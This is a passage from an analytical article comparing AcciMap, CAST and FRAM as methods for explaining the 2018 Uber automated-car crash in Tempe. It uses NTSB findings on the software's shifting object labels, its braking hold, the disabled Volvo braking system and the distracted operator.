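# CAST, AcciMap and FRAM Compared on Accidents Involving AI

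## The 2018 Tempe crash and the idea of systemic accident analysis

Systemic accident analysis explains an accident by the interactions among people, organisations, rules and machines rather than by a single root cause. AcciMap, CAST and FRAM are three methods of systemic accident analysis. Researchers first used them mainly for industrial plants, ships and aircraft, and have since tried them on accidents involving machine-learning software. They have applied all three to the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian.

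At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, March 18, a modified Volvo XC90 struck a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the ride-hailing company's automated-vehicle division, was testing the car on public roads. Uber's software was controlling the car, and a 44-year-old employee sat behind the wheel to monitor it.

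The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and the facts here come mainly from its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and a shorter technical paper, *Vehicle Automation Report*. The crash is useful for testing ways to explain such accidents, though it doesn't show how well automated cars drive today because Uber's 2018 software is long out of date.

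### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. It carried radar, cameras and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance with laser light. These sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The software tracked her until the collision but never identified that she was crossing the road.

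The reason lies in how the software predicted movement. It labelled each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The label usually came with a goal, such as driving along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. The software projected a path from this goal and the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

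From the car's logs and the cabin video, the NTSB reconstructed this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Label and predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | No detection yet | Operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar); no predicted path | Car travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar); standing still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle; standing still | |
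| 3.9 | Vehicle; driving along the lane to the car's left | Car leaves a curve, about 243 feet from the point of impact |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates several times between vehicle and other; path alternates between standing still and driving along the lane to the car's left | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle; standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle; riding along the lane to the car's left | |
| 1.5 | Other; standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round it to the right |
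| 1.2 | Bicycle; in the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; one-second hold on braking begins |
| about 1 | | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle; in the car's lane | Hold ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The middle column shows no object crossing the road until the last second and a half before impact. It lists a series of apparently new objects, each either stationary or travelling in the next lane. At 3.9 seconds, intermittently over the next second or so, and again at 2.5 seconds, a label lasted long enough for some history to build up. The software then applied the goal associated with that label and predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along its lane.

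The software could not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing mid-block, but it could project such a path from a pedestrian's measured speed as long as the label held, so a steady "pedestrian" label might have been enough to predict the crossing. It is less clear why the software produced the labels it did. In one passage, the NTSB links the wrong label to the location, because there was no crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalkers. In its later analysis, it treats the missing jaywalking goal as a path prediction problem and attributes the wrong label to the general difficulty of identifying objects. Neither passage explains how the sensor data led to those particular labels.

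Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which only braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or a very abrupt change in braking, could prevent a collision. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. The company told investigators that it worried about false alarms making a car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, though the car did not alert her when the second began. If the danger remained, the software braked up to its limit only if that would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even if harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

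So the operator was the safeguard. Her phone was at the bottom of the centre console, streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down there, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during the first lap. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice the woman and react in time to prevent the crash.

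### What Uber and Arizona had decided beforehand

The Volvo came with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber, with Volvo's help, arranged for both to switch off whenever the Uber software was driving. The companies said they did this because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brake unit could not choose between braking commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk across the road. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and was run by the system's maker, so its results may be too favourable. But Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided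 the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to note anything unusual. It then installed a tablet to simplify the note-taking and assigned both jobs to one person, which also allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB accepted that the tablet made the task easier, but found that the remaining operator still had more to do than before and no longer had a colleague to help keep watch and discourage misconduct.

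Uber banned phones at the wheel and had a camera pointing at every operator. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so because someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retraining nine and dismissing nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving before the crash.

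The fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block, and Uber trained them for this on a closed course with motorised dummies. The training programme treated jaywalkers as a known hazard, but the software design did not account for them. It is hard to say whose job it was to spot this mismatch. The group had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, doubled as safety manager.

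Nobody outside Uber was checking the safety of its testing either. A 2015 Arizona executive order allowed companies to test automated cars without applying. A second order, signed less than three weeks before the crash, required companies to submit a written statement if they tested cars with nobody inside. Uber's cars always carried an operator, so Uber did not file one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, had issued guidance and invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, but submission was voluntary and the agency did not evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB's final report, 16 developers had submitted one, while California alone had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator on board.

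### The probable cause and the argument against root causes

Congress requires the NTSB to determine the probable cause of the accidents it investigates. The board found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, its ineffective supervision of operators and its inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that rarely goes wrong. The board traced all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian, who had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, crossed outside a crosswalk and that Arizona's transportation department did too little to oversee testing.

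This statement only partly matches the rest of the investigation. The board made six recommendations: two to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. None concerns what an individual operator should do. Yet NHTSA does not appear in the probable cause or among the contributing factors. The shifting labels, the hold on braking and the disconnected Volvo system are also missing, although the board found that Uber managed the risk from the software's limitations badly and that both braking decisions made testing more dangerous. The phrase "risk assessment procedures" could cover them, but only readers who already know about them would see that.

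Asking whether the crash would have happened without a given factor produces a list of causes but no way to choose among them. The operator is a defensible choice, because she was breaking a rule she knew and would probably have prevented the crash if she had been watching the road. But by Volvo's figures, the factory brakes would also have prevented it in most variations. When Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through a later version of its software, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. A second operator might well have looked up in time, or kept the first one off her phone.

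Leveson makes this point in general terms in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. An investigator who works backwards through a chain of events can always add an earlier one, so the "root cause" depends on where the investigator decides to stop. If the purpose is to assign blame, the search tends to stop at a suitable person. Investigators also have a choice in how they link events they agree on. In 1995 an American Airlines pilot approaching Cali, Colombia, asked to fly by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon and turned the aircraft towards the mountains. Both events are undisputed, but Leveson lists seven explanations of how one led to the other, each of which fully accounts for the sequence. They include the pilot's failure to check the new course, a chart that did not match the computer's database,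 the design of the computer's display, the airline's training and the absence of an international standard.

The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Its analysis also looks beyond the operator's phone use. It cites decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and get worse as the automation becomes more reliable, and it calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency. In a concurring statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, also attributed complacency to Uber's managers, who dropped the second observer when testing seemed to be going well. These findings make the operator's lapse look like a product of the test programme. However, the report format still requires a statement of probable cause, and that statement focuses on the operator.

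*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) raises an older and more radical objection. Jens Rasmussen, who had spent decades studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, observed that people at work never follow written instructions to the letter. Whoever wrote the instructions could not foresee every local circumstance, and several tasks compete for attention at once. After an accident it is therefore always easy to find someone who broke a rule, which largely explains why accident reviews so often blame human error, in 70 to 80 per cent of cases by his figure.

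Rasmussen put more weight on how the conditions for an accident develop. Hazardous systems have several layers of defence. Weakening one has no visible effect while the others hold, so people under pressure to save money or effort keep weakening them, each without seeing what the rest have done. He traced this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where separate decisions about ship design, harbours, cargo, passenger numbers and timetables each made sense to the people who took them. Eventually an ordinary variation in behaviour sets off the accident. If that "root cause" had been removed, he argued, another would very likely have triggered an accident later. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, calls this process drift into failure, and argues that models which explain accidents by the inner workings and failings of operators and organisations have difficulty representing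 it.

The Tempe crash matches much of this. Uber disconnected Volvo's automatic braking because of radar interference, limited its own system's braking because of false alarms, and removed the second operator to run more cars. Each reason was sensible on its own, but each decision made safety depend more on one person's attention. The NTSB also noticed that these decisions added up, and judged the loss of the second operator more serious because the technical safeguards were already gone.

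It is harder to know whether another crash would have followed if this operator had been watching. The fleet's record gives little sign of it. Of 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018 in which the software was driving, 33 involved another vehicle hitting Uber's, and only two involved the test car striking something. But Uber caught 18 operators with phones even though it seldom checked, and people regularly crossed mid-block. It is reasonable to infer that a distracted operator would probably have encountered a jaywalker sooner or later, and a single case can give Rasmussen's claim little more support than that.

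Systemic accident analysis follows from these arguments. The analyst collects contributory factors, meaning the decisions, actions, conditions and omissions that helped cause the accident, and tries to show how they affected one another. In the Tempe case, these include the operator's phone use and the reasons nobody was checking for it. They also include a decorative brick path on the median of Mill Avenue, which looked like a walkway and led towards the place where the woman crossed, a few steps from signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk. The city of Tempe replaced the path with rocks after the crash. The analyst no longer has to single out one factor as the cause, but Leveson's problem partly remains, because somebody still has to decide how far out to look and which factors to omit.

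### Learned components and the missing broken part

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it out as rules. For example, developers of object-recognition software show it many labelled examples and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels well enough. The NTSB mentions only in passing that the development of automated driving relies on machine learning, and it does not list which parts of Uber's software were learned. The part that labelled objects very probably was learned. The instructions around it told the software to forget an object's history when its label changed, to treat objects labelled "other" as stationary, and to delay braking for a second. These look like ordinary rules that somebody at Uber wrote and somebody else could have read.

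Older methods of accident analysis have trouble with such a component. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues outline the history of these methods in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich pictured accidents as a row of falling dominoes. In 1962 engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree, a diagram that works back from a loss through the failures that could have combined to cause it. These methods break an accident into a sequence of parts and events, and analysts who use them tend to look for a faulty component or a human error.

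The Tempe crash involved no faulty component, at least in the usual sense. The automated driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Technicians had calibrated the sensors five days earlier, and investigators found no mechanical defect in the car. The software discarded the tracking history, held back braking and sounded its alert as Uber had designed it to. An analyst looking for a failed part would therefore be left with only the people involved to explain the crash.

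Accidents in which every part works as intended are older than machine learning. Leveson describes one at a chemical plant in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer did so. By coincidence, the catalyst had just been added and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase, so the flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents blew out into the atmosphere. More reliable parts would not have helped, because the accident came from the combination of their actions. Leveson is scornful of fault trees that contain a box reading "Software Fails", because software is a design and does not wear out or break.

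A learned component can also do harm while working as built, but it contains no single instruction that anyone could have corrected. In the reactor, an investigator could find the fatal instruction, read it and see what was wrong. An object recogniser has no line of code that tells it to call a woman with a bicycle a vehicle. Its developers know and accept that it will mislabel some fraction of the objects it detects, so any one mistake is part of its normal behaviour.

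According to the NTSB, Uber replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software, which recognised the pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. Among other changes, that version kept the tracking history when a label changed, allowed for jaywalkers and no longer suppressed braking. The replay is good evidence that better software would have prevented the collision. Replacing a cracked part with a sound one usually identifies the fault, but the replay cannot show which software changes made the difference or what had been wrong with the original labelling.

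The opacity of the trained classifier explains only part of the crash, though. Its changing labels, a nuisance on their own, became dangerous because an explicit rule discarded the record of the woman's movement each time the label changed, another rule kept the car from braking hard, and the person meant to make up for both was watching television. The NTSB came close to saying this when it concluded that the danger posed by an immature system's limitations depends on the safeguards around it. Leveson argues more generally that engineers can measure a valve's reliability on a workbench but can judge its safety only in the context of the plant where it is used.

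### Where the three methods come from

Stanton and colleagues analysed the Tempe crash with eight methods, including AcciMap, CAST and FRAM. Different people developed these three methods, which are based on somewhat different ideas of what an accident is.

AcciMap comes from Rasmussen's 1997 paper and his work with Inge Svedung. It is a diagram that places contributing factors on levels, from equipment and surroundings at the bottom to government at the top, and links them with arrows. Rasmussen's example was a lorry that ran into a ditch and spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. His diagram included factors ranging from a boulder at the roadside to national transport policy.

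CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) builds on STAMP, the accident model that Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2004. In STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control over a system's behaviour, whether the controller is a computer, a driver, a manager or a regulator. Leveson kept the upper levels of Rasmussen's scheme and extended the idea of control down to the engineering, where Rasmussen had drawn chains of events.

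Erik Hollnagel introduced the idea behind FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, in his 2004 book *Barriers and Accident Prevention* and devoted a book to the method in 2012. FRAM belongs to resilience engineering, which studies how systems cope with disturbance. It models what a system does as a set of linked functions whose outputs vary from day to day. In FRAM's model, an accident can come from functional resonance, in which ordinary variations in several functions combine into an unexpectedly large effect.

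The founders disagree with one another. Hollnagel divides the field into "Safety-I", which he says is how engineers now try to prevent accidents, and his own "Safety-II", which he regards as the basis of resilience. Leveson (2020) replies in *Safety III* that Hollnagel's Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done in at least 70 years.

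## The Tempe crash drawn as an AcciMap

An AcciMap shows an accident on one page, with a box for each contributing factor. *The AcciMap approach*, a guide from the oil and gas industry group HPOG, reports that analysts have used the method to analyse contaminated drinking water, the Toronto SARS outbreak, the explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant and several military aircraft accidents.

Rasmussen showed a finished AcciMap in 1997 but only outlined how to make one. In 2002, Svedung and Rasmussen's *Graphic representation of accident scenarios* still did not claim to offer a fully developed and tested tool. Other researchers have since written out the steps. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* lists ten from the latest guidelines, beginning with the aim of the analysis and ending with a check by subject experts.

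AcciMap's creators intended it for redesigning systems, which affects what belongs on the map. In *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) write that the criterion for an AcciMap is not "a truthful representation of facts" but whether it identifies every decision-maker who could have changed the course of events by departing from past practice, even if that person broke no rule. A box about a machine therefore matters mainly for the decisions behind it.

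### Levels and actors

The analyst first sets the levels. Rasmussen used six: government; regulators and associations; local government and company management; technical and operational management; physical processes and people's actions; and equipment and surroundings. Others have changed these to suit their field. *TRAM*, an adaptation for telecommunications failures, is based on a version with four layers: the outside world, the organisation, the physical world in which people act, and the outcomes. For the Tempe crash, Stanton and colleagues kept Rasmussen's six and added two at the top, for national committees and international influences, so that the map could include the bodies that write technical standards.

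The next step is to draw the actor map, which lists who shares responsibility for safety at each level. Stanton and colleagues named 19 actors, some of them objects. Drawing this map before the AcciMap is a later practice. Rasmussen and Svedung mapped several accidents, merged the results into a general AcciMap, and then extracted an actor map, which showed them whom to interview. When the actor map is drawn first, the analyst uses it as a checklist, asking what each actor did, or failed to do, that influenced the crash. An actor left off the list is easily left out of the whole analysis, and Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst chooses which actors to include.

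The answers become the boxes of the AcciMap. Stanton and colleagues found 39 decisions, actions and events leading up to the collision, and drew up 21 potential recommendations:

| Level | Actors | Examples of factors | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| International influences | International Organization for Standardization | No technical standard | New standards for vehicle automation and for road testing (2) |
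| National committees | Society of Automotive Engineers | No technical standards | The same two standards, at national level (2) |
| Federal and state government | Federal government, California, Arizona | Arizona's governor encourages testing | New laws on automation and on testing; compulsory permits (3) |
| Regulatory bodies and associations | California and Arizona regulators | California revokes Uber's vehicle registrations | Enforcement of those laws and permits (3) |
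| Company management and local government | Uber, Volvo, urban planners | Uber moves its testing to Arizona | Analysis of the driver's task, the driver's workload, and human and technical risks; a fenced median; better lighting (5) |
| Technical and operational management | Uber engineers | Volvo's safety system disabled; one driver on eight-hour shifts | Pilot studies; two drivers sharing tasks; dual controls; safety systems left on (4) |
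| Driving processes | Driver, pedestrian | Driver watches a show; car classifies object at third attempt | One driver watching the road at all times (1) |
| Equipment and environment | Automated vehicle, bicycle, road, median, junction, signs | Small, unlit signs; phone streaming | Phones in the glovebox (1) |

The AcciMap shows the automated vehicle as a single actor, on the same level as the bicycle and the road signs. It groups everyone who wrote, trained or tested the vehicle's software under "Uber engineers". It has no separate entry for NHTSA, which later received recommendations from the NTSB.

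### Arrows, and the road to Arizona

Much of the skill is in wording and linking the boxes. HPOG advises starting at the bottom with the immediate causes and tracing each one upwards. Each box should make clear what went wrong ("inadequate training", not "training"), and boxes at the organisational level and above should not single out individuals. An arrow should run from A to B only if B would probably not have occurred without A and no further factor needs to go between them. HPOG points out that a chain could in theory be traced back indefinitely, but it should reach at least the organisational level.

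One chain in the Tempe map starts with companies competing to release the first fully automated car. Uber had planned to test in California, where it argued it needed no permit because a driver would be present. California's regulators disagreed and revoked its registrations. Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test in his state. Uber set up a test programme there and recruited drivers, who got three weeks of training and worked eight-hour shifts. One of these drivers was at the wheel when the car hit the pedestrian.

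Most of these links pass HPOG's first test. If California had not revoked the registrations, Uber would probably not have moved when it did, and without the Arizona programme no Uber car would have been on Mill Avenue that night. But these links explain where the crash happened better than why. If Uber had obtained its permit and stayed in California, a car with the same software and a lone operator could have met someone crossing mid-block there. Arizona's welcome matters more if getting a Californian permit would have led somebody to question the software or the staffing, which an arrow between two boxes cannot show.

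The boxes also look equally certain when they are not. "Perceived economic growth associated with testing" appears on the map in much the same way as the car's speed at impact. In the text, Stanton and colleagues say only that the governor's decision was "likely" based on expected growth. Writing alone in a separate report on the same study for the RAC Foundation, a British transport research organisation, Stanton says only that it "may have been". A reader who sees only the diagram cannot tell that the speed was measured and the governor's motive was a guess.

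### What the recommendations leave out

HPOG tells analysts to write at least one practical recommendation for every factor in the finished map that somebody could change, control or compensate for, and to name the party responsible. Stanton and colleagues worked level by level. Ten of their 21 recommendations are for the top four levels, and all ten call for standards, laws or permits, with little detail on what these should contain beyond a head-up display and two testers per car. The proposals for Uber's technical managers are more specific. They include two drivers and a working Volvo braking system, each of which would have had a good chance of preventing this crash.

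None of the 21 recommendations addresses how the software recognised objects, predicted their paths or decided when to brake. The closest is that Uber should comprehensively analyse "human and technical risks", which could cover almost anything. The only recommendation at the lowest level, which includes the automated vehicle, is to put phones in the glovebox.

Rasmussen and Svedung warned that improvements suggested by a single AcciMap would very likely be ad hoc, so they wanted to merge the maps of several accidents first. Stanton and colleagues also want to combine maps from many collisions, to show investigators which actors and events recur. They made their Tempe map as a demonstration for a proposed British road-accident investigation body, and its recommendations are more fairly judged as examples than as a finished safety programme.

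### Five boxes for the software

Five of the 39 boxes describe Uber's software. One, at the level of technical management, reads "Design of Uber vehicle automation system". In the other four, which are among the driving processes, the vehicle detects an object, "classifies object at 3rd attempt", determines that emergency braking is needed, and does not alert the driver. Another box records that the automatic emergency braking was unable to respond.

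The number is small partly because Stanton and colleagues worked before the NTSB had finished its investigation, using its short preliminary report and news stories. The public account then was that the software had classified the woman as an unknown object, then a car, then a bicycle. In the RAC Foundation report, Stanton judged that later details were unlikely to change the comparison between methods. This seems reasonable for the upper levels of the map, since the history of the permits did not depend on the car's logs.

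The map is less accurate about the software. "Classifies object at 3rd attempt" implies that the system eventually recognised the pedestrian, and Stanton and colleagues write that the automation had "identified the pedestrian". According to the NTSB's final account, the software never identified her as a pedestrian, and it lost the record of her movement each time it changed her classification. The map also merges two braking decisions. It shows the computer requesting emergency braking and getting no response because engineers had disabled the Volvo system, supposedly to avoid an erratic ride. But Uber disconnected the Volvo system for technical reasons such as radar interference, and added the one-second hold to its own software because it worried about needless braking. An engineer who used the published map to decide what to fix would reconnect the Volvo system and leave the hold in place.

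### The software strand redrawn

The following version of the strand illustrates the AcciMap procedure using the facts in the NTSB's final report. It is not a published analysis. Each row represents one arrow.

| Level of the first factor | Factor | What it led to |
|---|---|---|
| Company management | Uber has no safety division or formal safety plan | Nobody reconciles the operators' training, which covers jaywalkers, with the software design, which does not |
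| Technical management | Unknown | The recogniser keeps changing the woman's label |
| Technical management | Uber's engineers write a rule that discards an object's history when its label changes | The software repeatedly treats her as a new object |
| Driving processes | The recogniser keeps changing her label | The software repeatedly treats her as a new object |
| Driving processes | The software repeatedly treats her as a new object | It predicts that she will stand still or travel along her lane |
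| Driving processes | It predicts that she will stand still or travel along her lane | It recognises the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Technical management | Uber adds a one-second hold to avoid violent braking at false alarms | The car does not brake hard when the software recognises the emergency |

An AcciMap can hold much more of the software than the published one does. Rasmussen and Svedung's decision boxes allow for points where "human (or automated) intervention" changed the course of events, so they can include the software holding back the brakes as well as a driver doing so. Redrawing the map also moves part of the software up a level, where discarding the history and holding back the brakes become engineers' decisions, which Uber was able to reverse later.

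The table has no arrow from "the design does not account for jaywalkers" to "the software does not predict that she will cross", because that link does not clearly pass the test for arrows. The missing goal of crossing mid-block applied to objects labelled as pedestrians, and the software never gave her that label. Adding the goal would have changed nothing unless it also changed her label, and the NTSB is not consistent on whether the two were connected. The first row is also weaker than the rest, because a company with a safety division could still have missed the mismatch.

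The software's behaviour also fits badly into an AcciMap. In HPOG's format, every arrow should point down towards the outcome and no cause should appear twice, which rules out loops. Yet for several seconds the software repeated the same cycle, in which it labelled the woman, started a tracking history, then changed the label and started a new history. The diagram has to reduce this to one box containing the word "repeatedly".

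Combinations of causes are also hard to show. Rasmussen's 1997 map of the oil spill had "&" symbols where several conditions had to coincide, and yes/no branches for questions such as whether the road maintenance was effective. Stanton and colleagues use plain boxes and arrows, and two arrows into one box don't show whether either cause would have been enough alone. In Tempe, the changing labels caused harm only in combination with the rule that erased the history, which an "&" symbol would have shown.

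The "unknown" in the second row is the most troublesome entry. HPOG tells analysts to fill every gap, so that each chain runs unbroken up to the organisation. An analyst would therefore feel some pressure to write "inadequate training of the recogniser". That would be a guess presented as a finding, because the NTSB never explained why the sensor data produced those labels. The analyst could investigate further instead, but the method gives little help with this. HPOG's list of example causes includes equipment that is defective, ageing, untidy or poorly maintained, but it has no entry for software, and the "training" it mentions is for staff.

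An analyst who knew the technology would ask which parts of the software Uber had fitted to data, and whether the examples included people pushing bicycles across unlit roads. They would also ask how often labels changed on an ordinary drive, and whether the engineers who wrote the history rule had seen that figure. HPOG tells analysts to ask how each cause occurred, which could lead to all of these questions. But the AcciMap procedure doesn't include them, so whether they come up depends on the analyst.

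### Missing reasons and missing lists

Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that an AcciMap highlights decisions rather than the factors that influenced them, and that it does not specifically identify what people were thinking. For example, most readers will see recklessness in the box "Decision to disable Volvo City Safety System" unless they know about the clashing radar frequencies, which make the decision look like an engineering compromise with a bad side effect.

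Rasmussen and Svedung meant the map as a starting point, a "conversation piece" for interviews with the people whose decisions it showed. The interviewer would find out what each person was trying to achieve, what information they received about the actual state of the system, whether they understood the hazard, and whether safety had any priority in their daily work. These questions are well suited to the rule that discarded tracking histories. Whoever wrote it may not have known how unstable the labels were, or may have known and assumed that the operator would cope, and each case needs a different remedy. Investigators who draw the map from published reports, as Stanton and colleagues did, cannot hold those interviews, so part of this weakness comes from using only half of the original procedure.

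AcciMap also has no built-in list of factor types. This makes it flexible enough for both outbreaks and aircraft accidents, but two analysts may find different factors or give the same factor different names, so nobody can count how often it occurs across accidents. Stanton and colleagues reply that researchers can add a list. Newnam, Goode and colleagues have done this for road freight crashes, sorting contributory factors into types at each of the six levels. Others have produced a scheme for led outdoor activities. For actor maps, McIlroy and colleagues have listed the possible actors in road collisions in five countries, including Britain and Bangladesh.

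The freight list also shows the limits of this remedy. Stanton and colleagues matched it against the Tempe crash and identified inadequate regulations, the work schedule, distraction inside the vehicle, and alcohol and drugs. These are all problems that arise around human drivers. The match includes nothing about labels, predicted paths or braking rules, as one would expect from a list compiled from lorry crashes. Stanton and colleagues recommend adapting the list for light vehicles, and elsewhere in the study they note, of a different method, that ready-made categories can confine analysts to certain types of failure. An analyst using the freight list for Tempe would find the phone quickly but might never examine the tracking history.

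A list suited to learned components would presumably have to be built from a collection of mapped failures, as the freight list was. A search for AcciMaps of AI failures from 2025 and 2026 found none.

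## The Tempe crash analysed with CAST

A CAST analysis covers controllers, meaning the people, organisations and programs that were supposed to keep the system safe, and the information each of them acted on. The boxes of an AcciMap instead hold decisions and events. CAST analyses software and people in the same way, which suits the Tempe crash because a program and an operator both had the job of stopping the car.

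### Constraints, controllers and process models

CAST applies STAMP, Leveson's accident model, which treats safety as a matter of constraints, or limits on how a system may behave. For example, two aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart. An accident happens when the parts of a system interact in a way that breaks a constraint, even if none of them fails. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) therefore defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, not by how likely and how severe failures are.

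Controllers enforce the constraints, and each works in a loop. When an operator keeps a reactor's pressure within limits, for example, the operator is the controller, the reactor is the controlled process, and opening a valve is a control action. A pressure gauge provides feedback, which the operator uses to form a process model, a picture of the reactor's state. The operator chooses the next control action using only this model, so if the gauge sticks, the operator may choose an action that suits the displayed pressure but not the actual one. A program also has a process model, usually in the variables that store its estimate of the current situation.

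Leveson's *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* gives the example of a Tupolev Tu-204 that landed in Moscow in 2012. Because the touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. In the software's process model the aircraft was still in the air, so the software kept the thrust reversers, which help an aircraft brake, from deploying. The pilots assumed the reversers were deploying as usual. With little runway left, they quickly raised the engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment. Each controller acted consistently with its own process model, but the two models contradicted each other.

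Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* lists four ways control becomes unsafe. A controller may take an action that creates a hazard, fail to take one that is needed, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue an action for too long or stop it too soon.

Control loops form a hierarchy in which a supervisor controls the operator, a company controls the supervisor and a regulator controls the company. Rules and instructions go down, and reports come up. The diagram of all these loops is the control structure. Leveson draws it in two halves, one for developing a system and one for operating it. Developers have to tell operators what they assumed about how people would use the system, and operators have to report what happens in practice. Rasmussen's scheme covered only the operating half and treated engineering as an input. Including development matters for a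 learned component, because development determines much of its behaviour.

### The five parts of an analysis

Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides the work into five parts. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)* summarises them along these lines:

1. Assemble basic information. The analyst defines the system and the loss, names the hazard (the state of the system that led to the loss) and the constraint that should have prevented it, and lists the events without drawing conclusions. The physical equipment and its safety devices also belong here.
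2. Model the control structure that existed for this type of hazard.
3. Analyse each component's role in the loss. The analyst works out why each controller did not prevent it.
4. Identify flaws in the structure as a whole. These cut across the components and include poor communication, safety culture, economic pressure, changes over time and the way an organisation stores what it knows about hazards.
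5. Create an improvement programme, with recommendations, somebody responsible for each, and a way of finding out whether they worked.

The third part provides most of the explanation. The analyst starts just above the physical process and moves up the structure. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four things to record for each component: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the flaws in its process model and the context that explains its behaviour.

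Leveson's analysis of the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows why the last two matter. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and kept heating it when it was already too hot. An investigator who stopped there would miss the reasons for their error. Nobody had trained these operators in start-ups, and the plant's control system, set up for normal running, gave them almost no help. They could not see how fast the temperature was rising and thought the reactor was warming too slowly. They also expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up. Everybody at the plant, including its designers, believed that the liquid used for warming could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated them. Knowing this, Shell can do more than tell operators to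 be careful. For instance, it can check for changes in the catalyst, which Leveson suggests as an early warning of rising risk.

CAST analysts assume that, apart from a few sociopaths, nobody does something they expect to cause an accident, so they ask why an action made sense to the controller at the time. This assumption is a rule for conducting an inquiry and doesn't establish that any particular person acted reasonably. Leveson leaves blame to the courts because it cuts investigations short and leads people to hide information. Phrases such as "she should have" are also a sign of hindsight bias, in which an analyst judges a decision by an outcome that the person could not see at the time.

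When evidence is missing, the analyst writes down a question. Leveson did this repeatedly for Moerdijk, because the Dutch Safety Board had finished its investigation and much of the information CAST requires was no longer available. An analyst following HPOG's advice for AcciMaps would be more tempted to guess.

### The published analysis of the crash

Stanton and colleagues drew a control structure for the Tempe crash that runs from the international context down to the operation of the car. At each level they looked for inadequately enforced constraints, poorly executed control actions, and poor or missing feedback.

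Stanton and colleagues found flaws at every level. At the top level, Volvo had allowed Uber's engineers to disable its safety system, and there were no international standards for safe vehicle automation. Federal and state governments had no regulations on risk assessment or safe testing, and the industry had no standard for testing on public roads. Local government was responsible for the misleading path on the median and the sign meant to correct it. Uber's training did not guard against phone use or against engineers disabling the Volvo system. At the lower levels, the pedestrian did not obey the sign, and the car misclassified her at first and did not warn the operator or brake. They concluded that the failures had to do "mainly with control rather than feedback".

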